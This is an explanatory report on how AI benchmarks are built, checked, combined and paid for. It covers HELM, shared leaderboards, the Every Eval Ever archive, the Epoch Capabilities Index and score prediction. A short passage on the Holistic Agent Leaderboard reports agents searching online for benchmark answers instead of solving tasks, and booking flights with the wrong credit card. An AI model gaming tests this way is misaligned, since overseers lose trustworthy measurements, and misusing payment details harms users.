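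### Are popular benchmarks better checked?

Eriksson and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre reviewed about 110 studies from 2014 to 2024 that criticize benchmarks. They sorted the problems into nine areas, including poor documentation, commercial pressure, manipulation of scores and tests that don't measure what they claim to. They conclude that a high citation count is not a good reason to trust a benchmark, and note that old and widely criticized ones such as MMLU remain in use.

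One problem the review describes appears only after a benchmark has become popular. Its questions can end up in the training data of new models, which can then memorize the answers. In a 2023 test, GPT-4 regularly solved easy Codeforces problems published before 5 September 2021 but none of those published later. Checking the answer keys wouldn't have revealed this. Yet in another study the review cites, only 9 of 30 models came with a report on whether their training data overlapped with the test.

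The review can show which problems exist but not how common they are, because its search began with one well-known critical paper, followed citations to others, and included only studies whose main subject was criticism. More than half of the studies date from 2023 or later, which could mean that benchmarks got worse or that more people were looking for problems.

Comparing the number of known errors in a popular benchmark and an obscure one doesn't reliably show which has more errors, because the number also depends on how hard people have looked. Suppose a popular benchmark has 50 faulty items and reviewers have found 40, while an obscure one of the same size has 100 and reviewers have found 5. The popular benchmark has eight times as many known errors, even though it has half as many in total.

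Popular benchmarks are checked more often, but not always thoroughly. GSM8K, MMLU and Humanity's Last Exam have all had outside reviews, which most benchmarks probably never will. Truong and colleagues write that, as far as they know, seven of the nine widely used benchmarks they studied had not been systematically revised before. That may slightly overstate the problem, because three of the seven are parts of MMLU, and other researchers had already published an error analysis of it. The expert in Truong and colleagues' study also found 16 more invalid questions in GSM8K after an earlier revision, though some may be grading faults that the revision didn't look for.

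Finding an error also doesn't remove it from the version that people use. Scores on a corrected benchmark aren't comparable with the old ones, so developers have a reason to keep the faulty version. Sanmi Koyejo, one of the Stanford researchers behind *Fantastic Bugs*, told Stanford HAI that most benchmark organizations responded to the work by agreeing that measurement should be more reliable, but that many were reluctant to commit to continuous improvement.

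The best way to find out whether popular benchmarks have fewer errors than obscure ones would be to have the same experts check random items from both groups, using one definition of an error and without knowing which benchmark each item came from. If the true error rates were 5% and 10%, about 430 independent items from each group would be enough to detect the difference with 80% power. But errors tend to cluster within benchmarks, because a careless benchmark maker produces many of them. If errors in items from the same benchmark had a correlation of 0.1, the experts would need ten items from each of about 80 popular and 80 obscure benchmarks.

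A cheaper study could estimate how many errors earlier reviews have missed. Two teams would check the same benchmark separately. Suppose the first team found 60 faulty items and the second found 50, with 40 on both lists. The second team would have caught two thirds of the first team's errors. If it also caught about two thirds of all the errors, there would be about 75 in total, five more than the teams found between them. The true number would probably be higher, because both teams are likely to notice the same obvious mistakes and overlook the same subtle ones.

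## What did HELM and later shared leaderboards achieve, and what did they cost?

Shared leaderboards produce far more complete score matrices than developers' separate reports do, because one team runs the same tests on every model. Stanford University's HELM filled 96% of its core matrix in 2022, and Princeton University's Holistic Agent Leaderboard filled nearly all of its matrix in 2025. Each team spent about $40,000 running models, and HELM also used about 19,500 hours of graphics processor (GPU) time. Both teams have stopped adding new models to their leaderboards, and Hugging Face retired its Open LLM Leaderboard in 2025.

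### How HELM works

Most earlier collections of language tests gathered existing datasets and scored each with one metric, usually accuracy. In *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) first listed the uses of a language model that people might care about and the qualities that matter in its answers, then chose which combinations to test. Starting from this list let them state what they had left out, such as question answering in neglected dialects of English.

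They call each use a scenario and define it by a task, a domain and a language, such as summarizing news articles in English. The 16 core scenarios cover six tasks: question answering, finding relevant documents, summarizing, judging whether a review is positive, detecting toxic comments, and sorting other kinds of text. The team scored them on seven kinds of metric:

- accuracy
- calibration, which is whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right
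- robustness, which is how accurate the model remains when the text contains typing errors or similar changes
- fairness, which includes how accurate it remains when the text is in another dialect
- bias in the text it writes
- toxicity of the text it writes
- efficiency

Sixteen scenarios and seven metrics make 112 combinations, of which the team could measure 98. Another 26 scenarios cover narrower topics, including reasoning, copyright and disinformation, for a total of 42.

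Finally, Liang and colleagues gave every model the same prompts, usually with five solved examples before the new question, and didn't train any model for a particular test. They tested 30 models from 12 organizations, including three closed models.

### Coverage before and after

HELM recorded which datasets other researchers had used to evaluate more than 40 language models. This earlier work covered 405 datasets, but the average model had results on only 17.9% of HELM's core scenarios, or about three of the 16. Several scenarios had no results for any model.

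Even 17.9% is a generous count, because it includes results from any later paper, under any conditions. For example, some published HellaSwag scores came from models given extra training for the test, and others from models that were only prompted. The original papers on Google's T5 and an early Anthropic model had no dataset in common. The HELM team knew of no public results for several of the 30 models, including Yandex's YaLM.

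HELM raised the average to 96.0%, or about 15 scenarios per model. Technical problems with particular models account for the rest.

### What the full matrix revealed

HELM made it possible to compare some models for the first time. Anthropic's 52-billion-parameter model ranked in the top three for accuracy, robustness and fairness, though it was about a tenth the size of the second most accurate model, from Microsoft and NVIDIA. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 ranked first on all three metrics. It and the Anthropic model were the only large models in the study trained to follow instructions, so Liang and colleagues suggest that such training has broad benefits. Two models from two companies are weak evidence for that, since the companies' methods differed in other ways too.

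The matrix also showed a difference between model size within and across families that is often hard to see in scattered results. Larger models were reliably more accurate than smaller ones in the same family, but size didn't predict accuracy well across families on any scenario. Even so, all ten of the most accurate models had at least 50 billion parameters.

Scoring the same answers on several metrics exposed weaknesses that accuracy alone would not have shown. On NarrativeQA, which tests models with questions about stories, the Microsoft and NVIDIA model had the third-highest score, 72.6%, but its score fell to 38.9% when the team altered the text to test robustness.

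On BBQ, the test of social bias, the three most accurate models were also the only three whose answers to ambiguous questions leaned towards common social prejudices. If bias and accuracy were unrelated among the 30 models, the chance of those three being the biased ones would be about one in 4,000. But the researchers noticed this pattern among many possible ones, so the evidence is weaker than that figure implies.

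Developers also learned that a popular shortcut, judging a model only by how well it predicts ordinary text, was unreliable. Across model families, prediction scores on The Pile, a large collection of text, were a poor guide to accuracy on HELM's scenarios. Some of the models had trained on The Pile, which may have distorted the comparison.

### One prompt for every model

Using the same prompt format for every model favours some models over others. Meta's OPT scored 79.1% on HellaSwag when each possible answer appeared in a separate prompt, but 30.2%, close to guessing, when all the answers appeared together as in a multiple-choice exam. The better format differed from model to model.

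Liang and colleagues knew this but chose simple, generic prompts to encourage developers to build models that respond well to plain language, without special wording for each model. They acknowledged that more elaborate prompts, such as ones that ask for step-by-step reasoning, could give better scores and perhaps different findings. HELM's rankings therefore show which models did best with HELM's prompts, and may not reflect the results a skilled user could get from each model.

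The range of scenarios was also narrow. All were in English, and nine of the 16 core scenarios were question answering. The team prioritized wide coverage and practical uses but had limited engineering time. It published a chapter on missing scenarios, metrics and models, but the average score still depends heavily on question answering.

### Where the money went

The study took 4,939 runs, in which the models answered 17.4 million queries and processed 12.2 billion tokens. Commercial providers charged $38,001, and the open models used the 19,500 GPU hours. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) puts the combined cost at roughly $100,000, which implies a price of about $3 per GPU hour. The total doesn't include the labour of the 50 authors.

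API fees varied widely by model. Evaluating AI21's J1-Jumbo cost $10,926, more than a quarter of the total, while OpenAI's small code-cushman-001 cost $85. Each open model took between 540 and 4,200 GPU hours.

In *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)*, Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues (2023) asked how much of this work was necessary to rank the models. They took HELM's published results for 37 models and recalculated the ranking a thousand times, each time using a random selection of the scenarios or of the items within them. If the ranking hardly changes between selections, the original choice was reliable.

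HELM's ranking depended little on its choice of items. With a tenth of them, the ranking was nearly the same, and with a 400th, the models still fell into the same small groups. The choice of scenarios mattered much more. With a different but equally reasonable set of datasets, two neighbouring models at the top would have swapped places about 22% of the time. HELM had grouped some datasets into one scenario, and giving every dataset equal weight instead reduced that rate to 14%.

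The formula for the general gap in the fourth section explains the difference. HELM's ranking used 16 scenarios and about 65,000 items. With that section's illustrative values, the standard error of the average gap between two models is about 1.3 points. Dropping nine tenths of the items would raise it only to about 1.5 points, while spreading the original 65,000 items over 64 scenarios would lower it to about 0.7. Much of the effort therefore went into extra items when more scenarios would have made the ranking more precise.

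HELM also tested each item with three different sets of solved examples. Perlitz and colleagues found that using each set on different items gave more reliable results for the same number of queries, because it covered more items.

They turned these findings into a cheaper procedure called Flash-HELM:

1. Test a new model on a very small sample of items and estimate its rank.
2. If the model is clearly too low to need a precise rank, stop.
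3. Otherwise repeat with a larger sample, moving through samples of 20, 50, 200 and 1,000 items.
4. Use the full set for a model that may be the best.

On seven models that the team hadn't used in its analysis, Flash-HELM produced ranks close to those from the full benchmark with up to 200 times less computation. HELM's developers later added the procedure to their software. The largest reductions come from weak models, which drop out early, so identifying the leader still takes a lot of computation.

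The savings also apply only to the overall ranking. Cutting 65,000 items to 650 would leave about 40 per scenario. Under the same illustrative assumptions, a comparison on one scenario could reliably detect only differences of about 30 points or more. Perlitz and colleagues could show which answers were unnecessary only because HELM had collected and published them all. Their results may not carry over to groups of models that are much closer in ability.

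### How a weaker model can change the winner

Perlitz and colleagues also found a fault in how HELM combined its scores. The leaderboard ranked models by mean win rate, which is the share of other models that a model beats on each scenario, averaged over all scenarios.

This score depends on which other models are on the list. Suppose A beats B on three of five scenarios, so A's mean win rate is 60% and B's is 40%. The developer of B then adds a smaller model, C, which scores just below B on every scenario. A beats both rivals on three scenarios and neither on the other two, so it stays at 60%. B now beats C everywhere, so it gets half the possible wins on three scenarios and all of them on the other two. Its mean win rate rises to 70% and it takes first place, although neither A's nor B's scenario scores have changed.

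On the real leaderboard, too, the top two models, from OpenAI and Cohere, swapped places depending on whether the list included Cohere's medium-sized model. Developers often release one model in several sizes, so such swaps can happen without anyone trying to manipulate the ranking.

### HELM since 2022

Stanford researchers later published more specialized leaderboards, including HELM Safety. The project entered maintenance mode on 1 June 2026. According to HELM's *Maintenance Mode Policy*, volunteers will keep the software and existing leaderboards available when they have time, but they won't add new features or add new evaluations to the leaderboards. The policy doesn't explain the decision.

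Contributors can still add a model or scenario to the software if it is widely used, has appeared in a peer-reviewed venue or is of significant interest to a particular community. An evaluator can therefore run HELM on a new model, but the score won't appear in the official table. HELM also warns that some tests may stop working as outside services change and companies withdraw old models. The reruns in the previous section showed that even updating a data-handling library can change which questions HELM uses.

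The existing scores remain useful for comparing the models already on the tables. But models released after June 2026 will have no official HELM scores, so the tables will become less useful for choosing among current models.

### Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard

Hugging Face's leaderboard covered many more models than HELM but used far fewer tests. It opened in 2023 and, according to Latent Space's *benchmarks 201*, quickly became the usual standard for open models. Developers submitted their models, and Hugging Face ran them all with EleutherAI's harness. Hugging Face says it has evaluated more than 11,000 models.

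In June 2024, the leaderboard replaced its original tests with six harder ones because leading models had come close to human scores on the old ones. *Challenging Human-Level Models*, a news article about the change, reports that the new tests were also meant to be harder to game. The new tests separated models again, but their scores weren't comparable with the old ones, so a model from 2023 had to take the new tests before anyone could compare it with a model from 2024.

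Running all the evaluations in one place also made it possible to correct all the scores at once. tairc's *Benchmark Leaderboards Need Footnotes, Not Just Rankings* describes how Hugging Face found in February 2025 that its software had rejected some correct mathematical answers because of their formatting. Hugging Face re-evaluated 3,751 submissions, which raised the average score on the mathematics test by 4.66 points and moved some models more than 200 places in the overall ranking. Sharing the software had allowed a single fault to affect thousands of models, but if thousands of developers had tested their own models, many of the faulty scores would probably have remained uncorrected.

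Hugging Face retired the leaderboard in March 2025. The announcement, posted on its site by burtenshaw, recommended several others that the community maintains, including ones for images, agents and human preferences. The post gives no direct reason for the closure but describes the new arrangement as more sustainable, because people "share the load" and don't rely on one company. A developer complained in reply that independent model builders had lost the place where they could measure their work against everyone else's.

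Spreading the work over many leaderboards makes each one cheaper to run, but nobody then ensures that the same models appear on all of them. Under the old system, every listed model had scores on the same six tests. Hugging Face's *Accessing Benchmark Leaderboard Data* describes a newer system in which each benchmark has its own leaderboard, so two models may have no leaderboard in common.

Ai2, a non-profit research institute, also announced that it would archive its shared leaderboards in mid-May 2025 and accept no more submissions.

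### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

Agents are harder to test than models that only answer questions. They may need a web browser, a code repository or a database, and a single task can use hundreds of thousands of tokens. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports that setting up one benchmark could take a person a week and running it could take several more weeks.

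Only two of the nine benchmarks they chose previously had results for four or more of their models with the same scaffold. They built a harness that connects to any scaffold through one simple function, spreads the tasks over hundreds of virtual machines, and records every model call and its cost. It cuts evaluation time from weeks to hours.

They then ran nine models on nine benchmarks of programming, web browsing, scientific work and customer service. They tested every combination except Claude Opus 4.1 on Online Mind2Web, a set of 300 web tasks. The study's 21,730 agent runs, each an attempt at one task, cost about $40,000, or about $1.84 each.

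The records of the agents' work turned out to be as valuable as the scores, because they revealed problems that a table of final scores would not have shown. Some agents looked for the benchmark's answers online instead of solving the task, and some booked flights with the wrong credit card. The team also discarded the results from one scaffold for TAU-bench, the customer-service test, after discovering that it had leaked information about the answers.

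One of the paper's more surprising findings is that more reasoning effort lowered accuracy in most comparisons. These comparisons all come from three models, since the others had only one effort setting. Each configuration ran only once, so some of the drops may be noise.

Scaffolds complicate the rankings further. Batzner and colleagues list the leaderboard's results on CORE-Bench Hard, in which agents reproduce the computations in 45 scientific papers:

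| Scaffold | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| CORE-Agent | 51.1% | 42.2% |
| Claude Code | 42.2% | 77.8% |

The newer model scored lower than the older one with the leaderboard's original scaffold, but far higher with Claude Code. Manual grading then raised its score from 77.8% to 95.5%, and the team declared the benchmark solved, according to the website of Princeton University's *HAL* project. Standardizing the scaffold makes a comparison fair in one sense, but a scaffold built for older models can hide what a newer model can do.

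The team had planned to keep the leaderboard going for two years and add new models. It now says on its website that it has paused those updates to work on measuring reliability, such as whether an agent behaves consistently. The notice was still up in November 2026, and the site's total of 26,597 attempts was the same as in April. Several foundations and Princeton programmes fund the project. OpenAI and Google, whose models are on the leaderboard, have donated credits for running them.

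### What it costs to test an agent

The Hugging Face article lists the costs of many current benchmarks. In this table, an evaluation is one model or agent taking the whole test.

| Benchmark | Content | Cost of one evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 50 software faults | $4–$1,600 |
| Online Mind2Web | 300 web tasks | $5–$1,610 |
| GAIA | Research questions | $7.80–$2,829 |
| MLE-bench | 75 machine-learning competitions | about $5,500 |
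| PaperBench | 20 research papers to replicate | about $9,500 |

The wide ranges reflect differences in model prices, scaffolds and the number of tokens an agent uses. Spending more doesn't reliably lead to a better score. On Online Mind2Web, Claude Sonnet 4 with one scaffold completed 40% of the tasks for $1,577, while GPT-5 with a different scaffold completed 42% for $171.

Most of these prices cover one attempt at each task. The article multiplies the original bill by eight to estimate that running the whole Holistic Agent Leaderboard study eight times would cost about $320,000. On a benchmark with 50 tasks, Miller's example values from the third section give a minimum detectable difference of about 26 points with one run and 15 with eight, so even eight runs couldn't separate models that are ten points apart. The first- and third-placed entries on SWE-bench Verified Mini are at 72% and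 68%, a difference of two tasks.

Reducing the number of items works less well for agents than for ordinary questions. On MMLU, researchers have cut 14,000 questions to 100 with an error of about 2%. The best comparable method for agents keeps only tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier attempts solved, which reduces the work by a factor of 2 to 3.5. Each remaining task is still long and expensive, and its outcome varies from run to run. The article identifies no general way to reduce the work for benchmarks that require training a new model for every evaluation.

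The article therefore argues that evaluators should share their detailed results, so that a university, an auditor and a journalist don't each pay for the same test. It comes from the EvalEval Coalition, which runs the Every Eval Ever archive, and three of its four authors worked on the archive. Most of the cost figures come from published papers and the Princeton leaderboard, so readers can check them.

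The article's strongest claim for sharing is that using each expensive result twice would save more money than every method of shortening tests combined. This is harder to accept, because using a result twice halves the cost per use, while shortening an agent test saves between half and 71% of the cost by the article's own figures. The claim is more plausible for benchmarks that require training, since those can't be shortened. Evaluators can also do both by sharing the results of shortened tests.

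### How Every Eval Ever keeps its records

Every Eval Ever mainly requires labour to collect and check results, because it doesn't run any tests. Batzner and colleagues designed its format with detailed comments from about 40 researchers and less formal ones from about 110 more.

Each record is a text file about one evaluation of one model. It has places for four kinds of information:

- who ran the test and whether they also developed the model
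- which model they tested and how they reached it
- the settings, such as temperature
- the scores and what they mean, including whether a lower number is better

A second, optional file holds the individual questions and answers. Only a few fields are required, which is why so many records lack the settings described in the previous section, but a stricter rule would have excluded most existing results.

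Converters translate results from HELM, EleutherAI's harness and Inspect into this format. This can require combining files. HELM, for example, stores the details of one run in several files, which the converter has to match up. Contributors have also written converters for public leaderboards.

Conversion can introduce new errors. When a record from EleutherAI's harness has no numerical score for an individual answer, the converter enters zero and marks the answer wrong. Anyone who later studies those answers could mistake a missing score for a failure by the model.

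An automatic check validates the structure of each new record and flags likely duplicates, and then a maintainer reviews the record. Neither step involves rerunning the benchmark, so an inaccurate score in the correct format can get through.

Maintainers never edit or delete an accepted record. They either add a corrected version and link the two, or mark the record as retracted and give a reason. If two evaluators report different scores, the archive keeps both, as it does with LLaMA 65B's conflicting MMLU scores from the previous section, each labelled with its harness. If a developer objects to a result, maintainers can label it as disputed, but they don't decide which of two valid runs is right. No such dispute had arisen when the paper was published, so the procedure was untested.

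Maintainers have the final say on contested changes to the format. They try to reach consensus, and if they can't, they record the majority decision and the objections.

This policy preserves evidence but leaves the analyst to remove duplicates and decide which scores are comparable. The archive also depends on what people choose to contribute.

The archive does protect results from leaderboards that have stopped growing. Hugging Face's leaderboard, Stanford's HELM group and the Princeton team together supplied about 14% of its results, and those scores will still be available if their websites disappear.

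Batzner and colleagues estimate that rerunning all of the roughly 230,000 evaluations would cost between $4,000 and $368,000, depending on the price of the models and whether another model grades the answers. Their middle estimate is $221,000. All three figures assume that each evaluation has 1,000 short questions and uses 120,000 tokens before grading. HELM's runs in 2022 used about 2.5 million tokens each, some 20 times as many, and agents can use far more. They call their estimate a vast underestimate.

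## Can scores from different benchmarks be combined into one reliable comparison?

Analysts can combine scores from different benchmarks to reliably compare models that differ widely in general ability, as long as enough models were tested on more than one benchmark. The combined score is much less reliable for ranking models of similar ability, and it is a poor measure of skills or failures that don't correlate with general ability.

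### Why a plain average fails

Three invented models, X, Y and Z, have taken some of three benchmarks. These are their scores in percent:

| | Easy | Medium | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | – | 73 | 27 | 50 |
| Model Y | 88 | 50 | – | 69 |
| Model Z | 73 | – | – | 73 |

Z has the highest average but is probably the weakest of the three. Y beat Z by 15 points on the easy benchmark, and X beat Y by 23 points on the medium one. Z ranks first only because it wasn't tested on anything harder than the easy benchmark. Real score matrices have similar missing entries, as the second section showed.

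### Estimating ability and difficulty together

Exam boards have the same problem when students sit different papers. Item response theory, which they developed to solve it, estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty at the same time. AI researchers put models in the place of students, and sometimes whole benchmarks in the place of questions. The formula is then

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

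- C is the model's ability.
- D is the benchmark's difficulty, defined as the ability at which a model would score 50%.
- α is the benchmark's slope, which sets how quickly scores rise as ability increases.

The Rasch model, which Truong and colleagues used to find faulty items, is this formula with a slope of 1, applied to single questions.

Suppose all three benchmarks in the example have a slope of 1. A model then scores 50% when its ability equals the benchmark's difficulty, 73% when its ability is one unit higher, and 88% when it is two units higher. The medium benchmark puts X one unit above Y, and the easy one puts Y one unit above Z. X is therefore two units above Z, although no benchmark tested both. The formula also predicts that X would score 95% on the easy benchmark and that Z would score 27% on the medium one.

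X and Z can be compared only through Y. Without Y, an analyst could add five units to X's ability and to the difficulty of the medium and hard benchmarks without changing any predicted score. The data would fit equally well whether X was far better than Z or far worse. More questions or repeated runs wouldn't help, because no score would connect X and its benchmarks to Z and its benchmarks.

An indirect comparison is also less precise than a direct one. With 100 items on each benchmark, the standard error is about 0.3 units for X's lead over Y and about 0.5 for its lead over Z, which is estimated indirectly. The indirect comparison also depends on Y being a typical model. If Y's training suited the easy benchmark and raised its result there by one unit, Z would look one unit weaker than it is. Using several linking models reduces this risk because their peculiarities partly cancel out.

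Two large collections of scores can end up on separate scales if they overlap too little. According to *Epoch AI*, an unofficial reference page about the research group, Anthropic adapted the group's index for internal use, and its version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks. Most of the models come from Epoch AI's public data, while most of the benchmarks are Anthropic's own. There is so little overlap that Anthropic's internal scores aren't directly comparable with the public ones.

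### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's public Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is the main working example of this method. It combines 41 benchmarks into one number per model, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which Google DeepMind funded and two of its researchers co-wrote, but Epoch AI runs the index independently.

The 2025 paper started with every ability and difficulty at zero and every slope at one. A program then adjusted them all together to minimize the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty for extreme values. It estimated 255 numbers (179 abilities, 38 difficulties and 38 slopes) from 1,324 scores, about five scores for each number.

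The data don't determine where the scale starts or how large its units are, so someone has to choose both. The paper set the difficulty of WinoGrande, an old common-sense test, to zero and its slope to one. The public index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates the slope with WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles. Both benchmarks have a difficulty of 145.4.

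| | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Slope | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Expected score at an ECI of 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at an ECI of 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

Near that difficulty, a one-point difference in ECI corresponds to a difference of about two percentage points on WeirdML and five on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI is therefore better at distinguishing models of similar ability, but only within a narrow range. Models outside that range all score close to 0% or 100%.

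#### How certain the scores are

The original paper's error bars showed how far a model's ability could move before the fit became 5% worse, which isn't the same as a confidence interval. In *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, Barry (2026) announced a replacement that produces at least 4,000 plausible sets of abilities, difficulties and slopes instead of one best fit. A model's published score is its average across these sets, and its 90% credible interval leaves out the lowest and highest 5%. To be included, a model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90%, after adjustment for each benchmark's scoring range.

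These intervals matter most at the top of the ranking. In a table that Epoch AI apparently made with the older method, GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3 (interval 158.4 to 170.3) and Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0 (158.2 to 169.2). The 0.3-point gap is far too small to rank them. But two models with overlapping intervals aren't necessarily tied, because some of the uncertainty is about the scale itself and shifts all the leading models' scores up or down together. A better test, which the Bayesian method allows, is to count how often one model is ahead of the other across the plausible sets.

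Perfect scores cause a separate problem. On the logistic curve, only a model of infinite ability would be expected to get everything right, so the program replaces 100% with 99.9%. On a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope, a score of 99.9% alone would put a model 33 points above the benchmark's difficulty, while 99% would put it only 22 points above. The model's other scores reduce this effect, but Tim H (2026) argues in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the choice of replacement value still affects the index.

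#### What the index measures well and badly

The ECI's formula reproduces most scores fairly well. It explains an average of 81% of the variation between models on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, and 71% on those with more than 25. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* also compared its ability estimates with METR's time horizons, which measure the length of tasks, in human working time, that a model can complete at a given success rate. The estimates explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, while the median single benchmark explained 62%. This agreement is encouraging because the fit used no time-horizon data, but some of it was inevitable because newer models do better on both measures.

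The exceptions follow a pattern. Claude models tended to do better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Several Gemini models showed the reverse. Newer models' rankings also vary by subject. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the general index, but Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164 on an index limited to software engineering. The general ranking would have misled a company choosing a model for programming.

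The index is better suited to measuring progress over several years because it can compare models that have no test in common. Epoch AI calculates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

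Such rates depend on the formula, however. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ and argues that modelling assumptions determine the size of its units. A rise from 130 to 140 need not be the same improvement outside the model as a rise from 150 to 160. The ranking of models with widely separated scores depends much less on these assumptions.

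Estimating model ability and test difficulty together corrects for easy tests, but selective reporting can still make a model's estimated ability too high. Epoch AI reduces this bias by running some tests itself and using independent leaderboards. It also warns that developers can train for popular benchmarks and that a highly specialized model may score low despite being excellent in its own field.

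### Using the same theory to shorten tests

Researchers had already used item response theory to make single benchmarks cheaper. In *tinyBenchmarks* (2024), which Zeng and Papailiopoulos discuss as earlier work, Polo and colleagues used it to pick a small set of informative questions. The method has four steps:

1. Fit the theory to many earlier models' answers to every question.
2. Choose a small set of questions that represents the rest.
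3. Give those questions to a new model and estimate its ability.
4. Use the fitted curves to predict how it would do on the remaining questions.

This is how researchers cut MMLU from 14,000 questions to 100 with an error of about 2%. If the 100 questions were chosen at random, the estimate for a model that gets 70% right would be off by nearly four points on average. Choosing the questions well therefore reduced the error about as much as tripling their number would have.

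A later project, MetaBench, covered six benchmarks with 28,632 items. According to *A Statistical Audit of Physical AI Benchmark Redundancy*, it reconstructed the full scores from fewer than 3% of the items, but its estimates came from the answers of more than 5,000 models. A new benchmark with results for 13 models can't be shortened this way. An error of two points is also too large to separate models that are one point apart.

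### Predicting scores that nobody measured

Zeng and Papailiopoulos predict whole benchmark scores instead of answers to single questions. They use the 2,604 scores in the matrix of 84 models and 133 benchmarks described in the second section. They compared 84 combinations of method and data transformation. The best one that could predict every missing score, which they call BenchPress, first converts each score p to its logit, ln(p/(1 − p)). This stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where a small change in score can reflect a large change in ability.

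BenchPress then gives each model two numbers and each benchmark two weights. It predicts the logit of a score by multiplying each of the model's numbers by the matching weight and adding the results. It fits the models' numbers while holding the weights fixed, then fits the weights while holding the numbers fixed, and repeats until the values stop changing. The ECI works similarly but describes a model's ability with a single number.

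To test the method, the researchers hid scores that they already had and compared them with the predictions.

| What BenchPress had to predict | Median error |
|---|---|
| Hidden scores throughout the matrix | 4.6 points |
| A model's other scores, from the five most useful benchmarks | 3.93 points |
| A model's other scores, from five cheaper benchmarks | 4.55 points |
| Scores of 27 new models, from five scores each and a matrix of older models | 4.83 points |

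The five most useful benchmarks were GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam, Codeforces, MMLU-Pro and ARC-AGI-1.

Half the predictions were off by more than the median error of 4.6 points. If the errors follow a normal distribution, a prediction is about as precise as a score measured on 54 questions. Two models' predicted scores would have to differ by about 19 points for the difference to be statistically significant, assuming their errors are unrelated. Some of the error comes from run-to-run noise and harness differences in the hidden scores.

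The completed matrix preserved 92.1% of the pairwise rankings on individual benchmarks, but only with a five-point tolerance on the true scores. The figure therefore doesn't show how reliably the matrix ranks systems with close scores at the top of a leaderboard.

Predictions were less reliable for models and benchmarks with few known scores, and when the matrix had no similar models, no related benchmarks or no recent models. Zeng and Papailiopoulos use these factors, together with the disagreement among several prediction methods, to estimate the probability that each prediction is trustworthy and to give it a 90% interval.

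#### Predicted and measured scores

The test on hidden scores may overstate the method's accuracy on truly empty cells. Somebody chose to measure and publish every hidden score, usually for a popular model on a popular benchmark. The empty cells involve more obscure combinations of model and benchmark, for which the matrix contains less relevant information.

A predicted score also adds no new evidence about a model, because it is calculated from scores already in the matrix. The average model has 31 measured scores out of a possible 133. An analyst who filled in the other 102 with predictions and treated all 133 as measurements would calculate a standard error about half as large as it should be.

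The difference between predicting a score and measuring it matters most for safety. Suppose two models have taken the same tests and earned identical scores, but one gives dangerous answers to requests in Welsh. BenchPress would predict the same result for both on a Welsh safety test, because their known scores are the same. Most of the measured scores are for mathematics, programming, tool use and knowledge, so an average error of a few points is little reassurance about safety tests, some of which have almost no correlation with capability. Rare failures are even harder to predict, since a real test with hundreds of prompts can miss them.

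A new kind of model poses a similar risk. When reasoning models arrived in late 2024, the known relationships between benchmark scores came from models that answered without long reasoning. A method trained on those earlier models could have underestimated reasoning models' scores in mathematics and overestimated their scores elsewhere, and only running the tests would have revealed the errors.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos say that a benchmark is still worth running even if its scores can be predicted. Running it can reveal where a model fails or whether the model has already seen the questions. Predictions can help evaluators decide which tests to run first. They can also help evaluators check measured scores, since a result 20 points above its prediction may be due to leaked questions or a faulty harness. But a leaderboard that includes predictions should label them clearly.

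### How many abilities do benchmarks measure?

Both the ECI and BenchPress assume that a few factors explain most differences in scores. A factor is a weighted combination of benchmarks that tend to rise and fall together. These analyses disagree about how many are needed:

| Data | Models | Benchmarks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core set in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* | 19 | 5 | One factor explains 90% of the variation |
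| Tests from HELM | 29 | 27 | Three factors explain 82% |
| Tests relevant to physical AI | 51 | 12 | One factor explains 55% |
| Epoch AI's data in *The Evaluation Blind Spot* | 49 | 31 | About 7 effective dimensions |

The last result comes from Jason Wang (2026), in *The Evaluation Blind Spot*. The number of effective dimensions is

(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

where each λ is the variation that one factor explains. The result is 1 if a single factor explains everything, and it equals the number of benchmarks if they are all unrelated. For the 31 benchmarks in Epoch AI's data it is 7.1, or 5.7 among the better half of the models. Krakauer's five benchmarks have only about 1.2 effective dimensions by the same formula.

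Much of this difference comes from the choice of tests and models. Krakauer's five benchmarks cover knowledge, mathematics, programming and science, while the 31 also cover agents, images and writing. Krakauer also notes that mixing early and late models inflates the correlations. Jason Wang examined three other collections and found that keeping only the better half of the models raised the number of effective dimensions from a range of 1.9 to 2.6 to a range of 2.9 to about 4.8.

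The figure for Epoch AI's data also depends on the estimates used to fill empty cells (imputation). Filling them with each benchmark's average score would weaken the correlations and add apparent dimensions, while filling them with predictions from a few factors would do the opposite. An effective dimension of 7.1 implies a typical correlation of about 0.33 between two of the 31 benchmarks, far below the median of 0.73 that Epoch AI reports for a smaller set of 17. The sets differ, but the gap is large enough to make "six or seven" a rough estimate.

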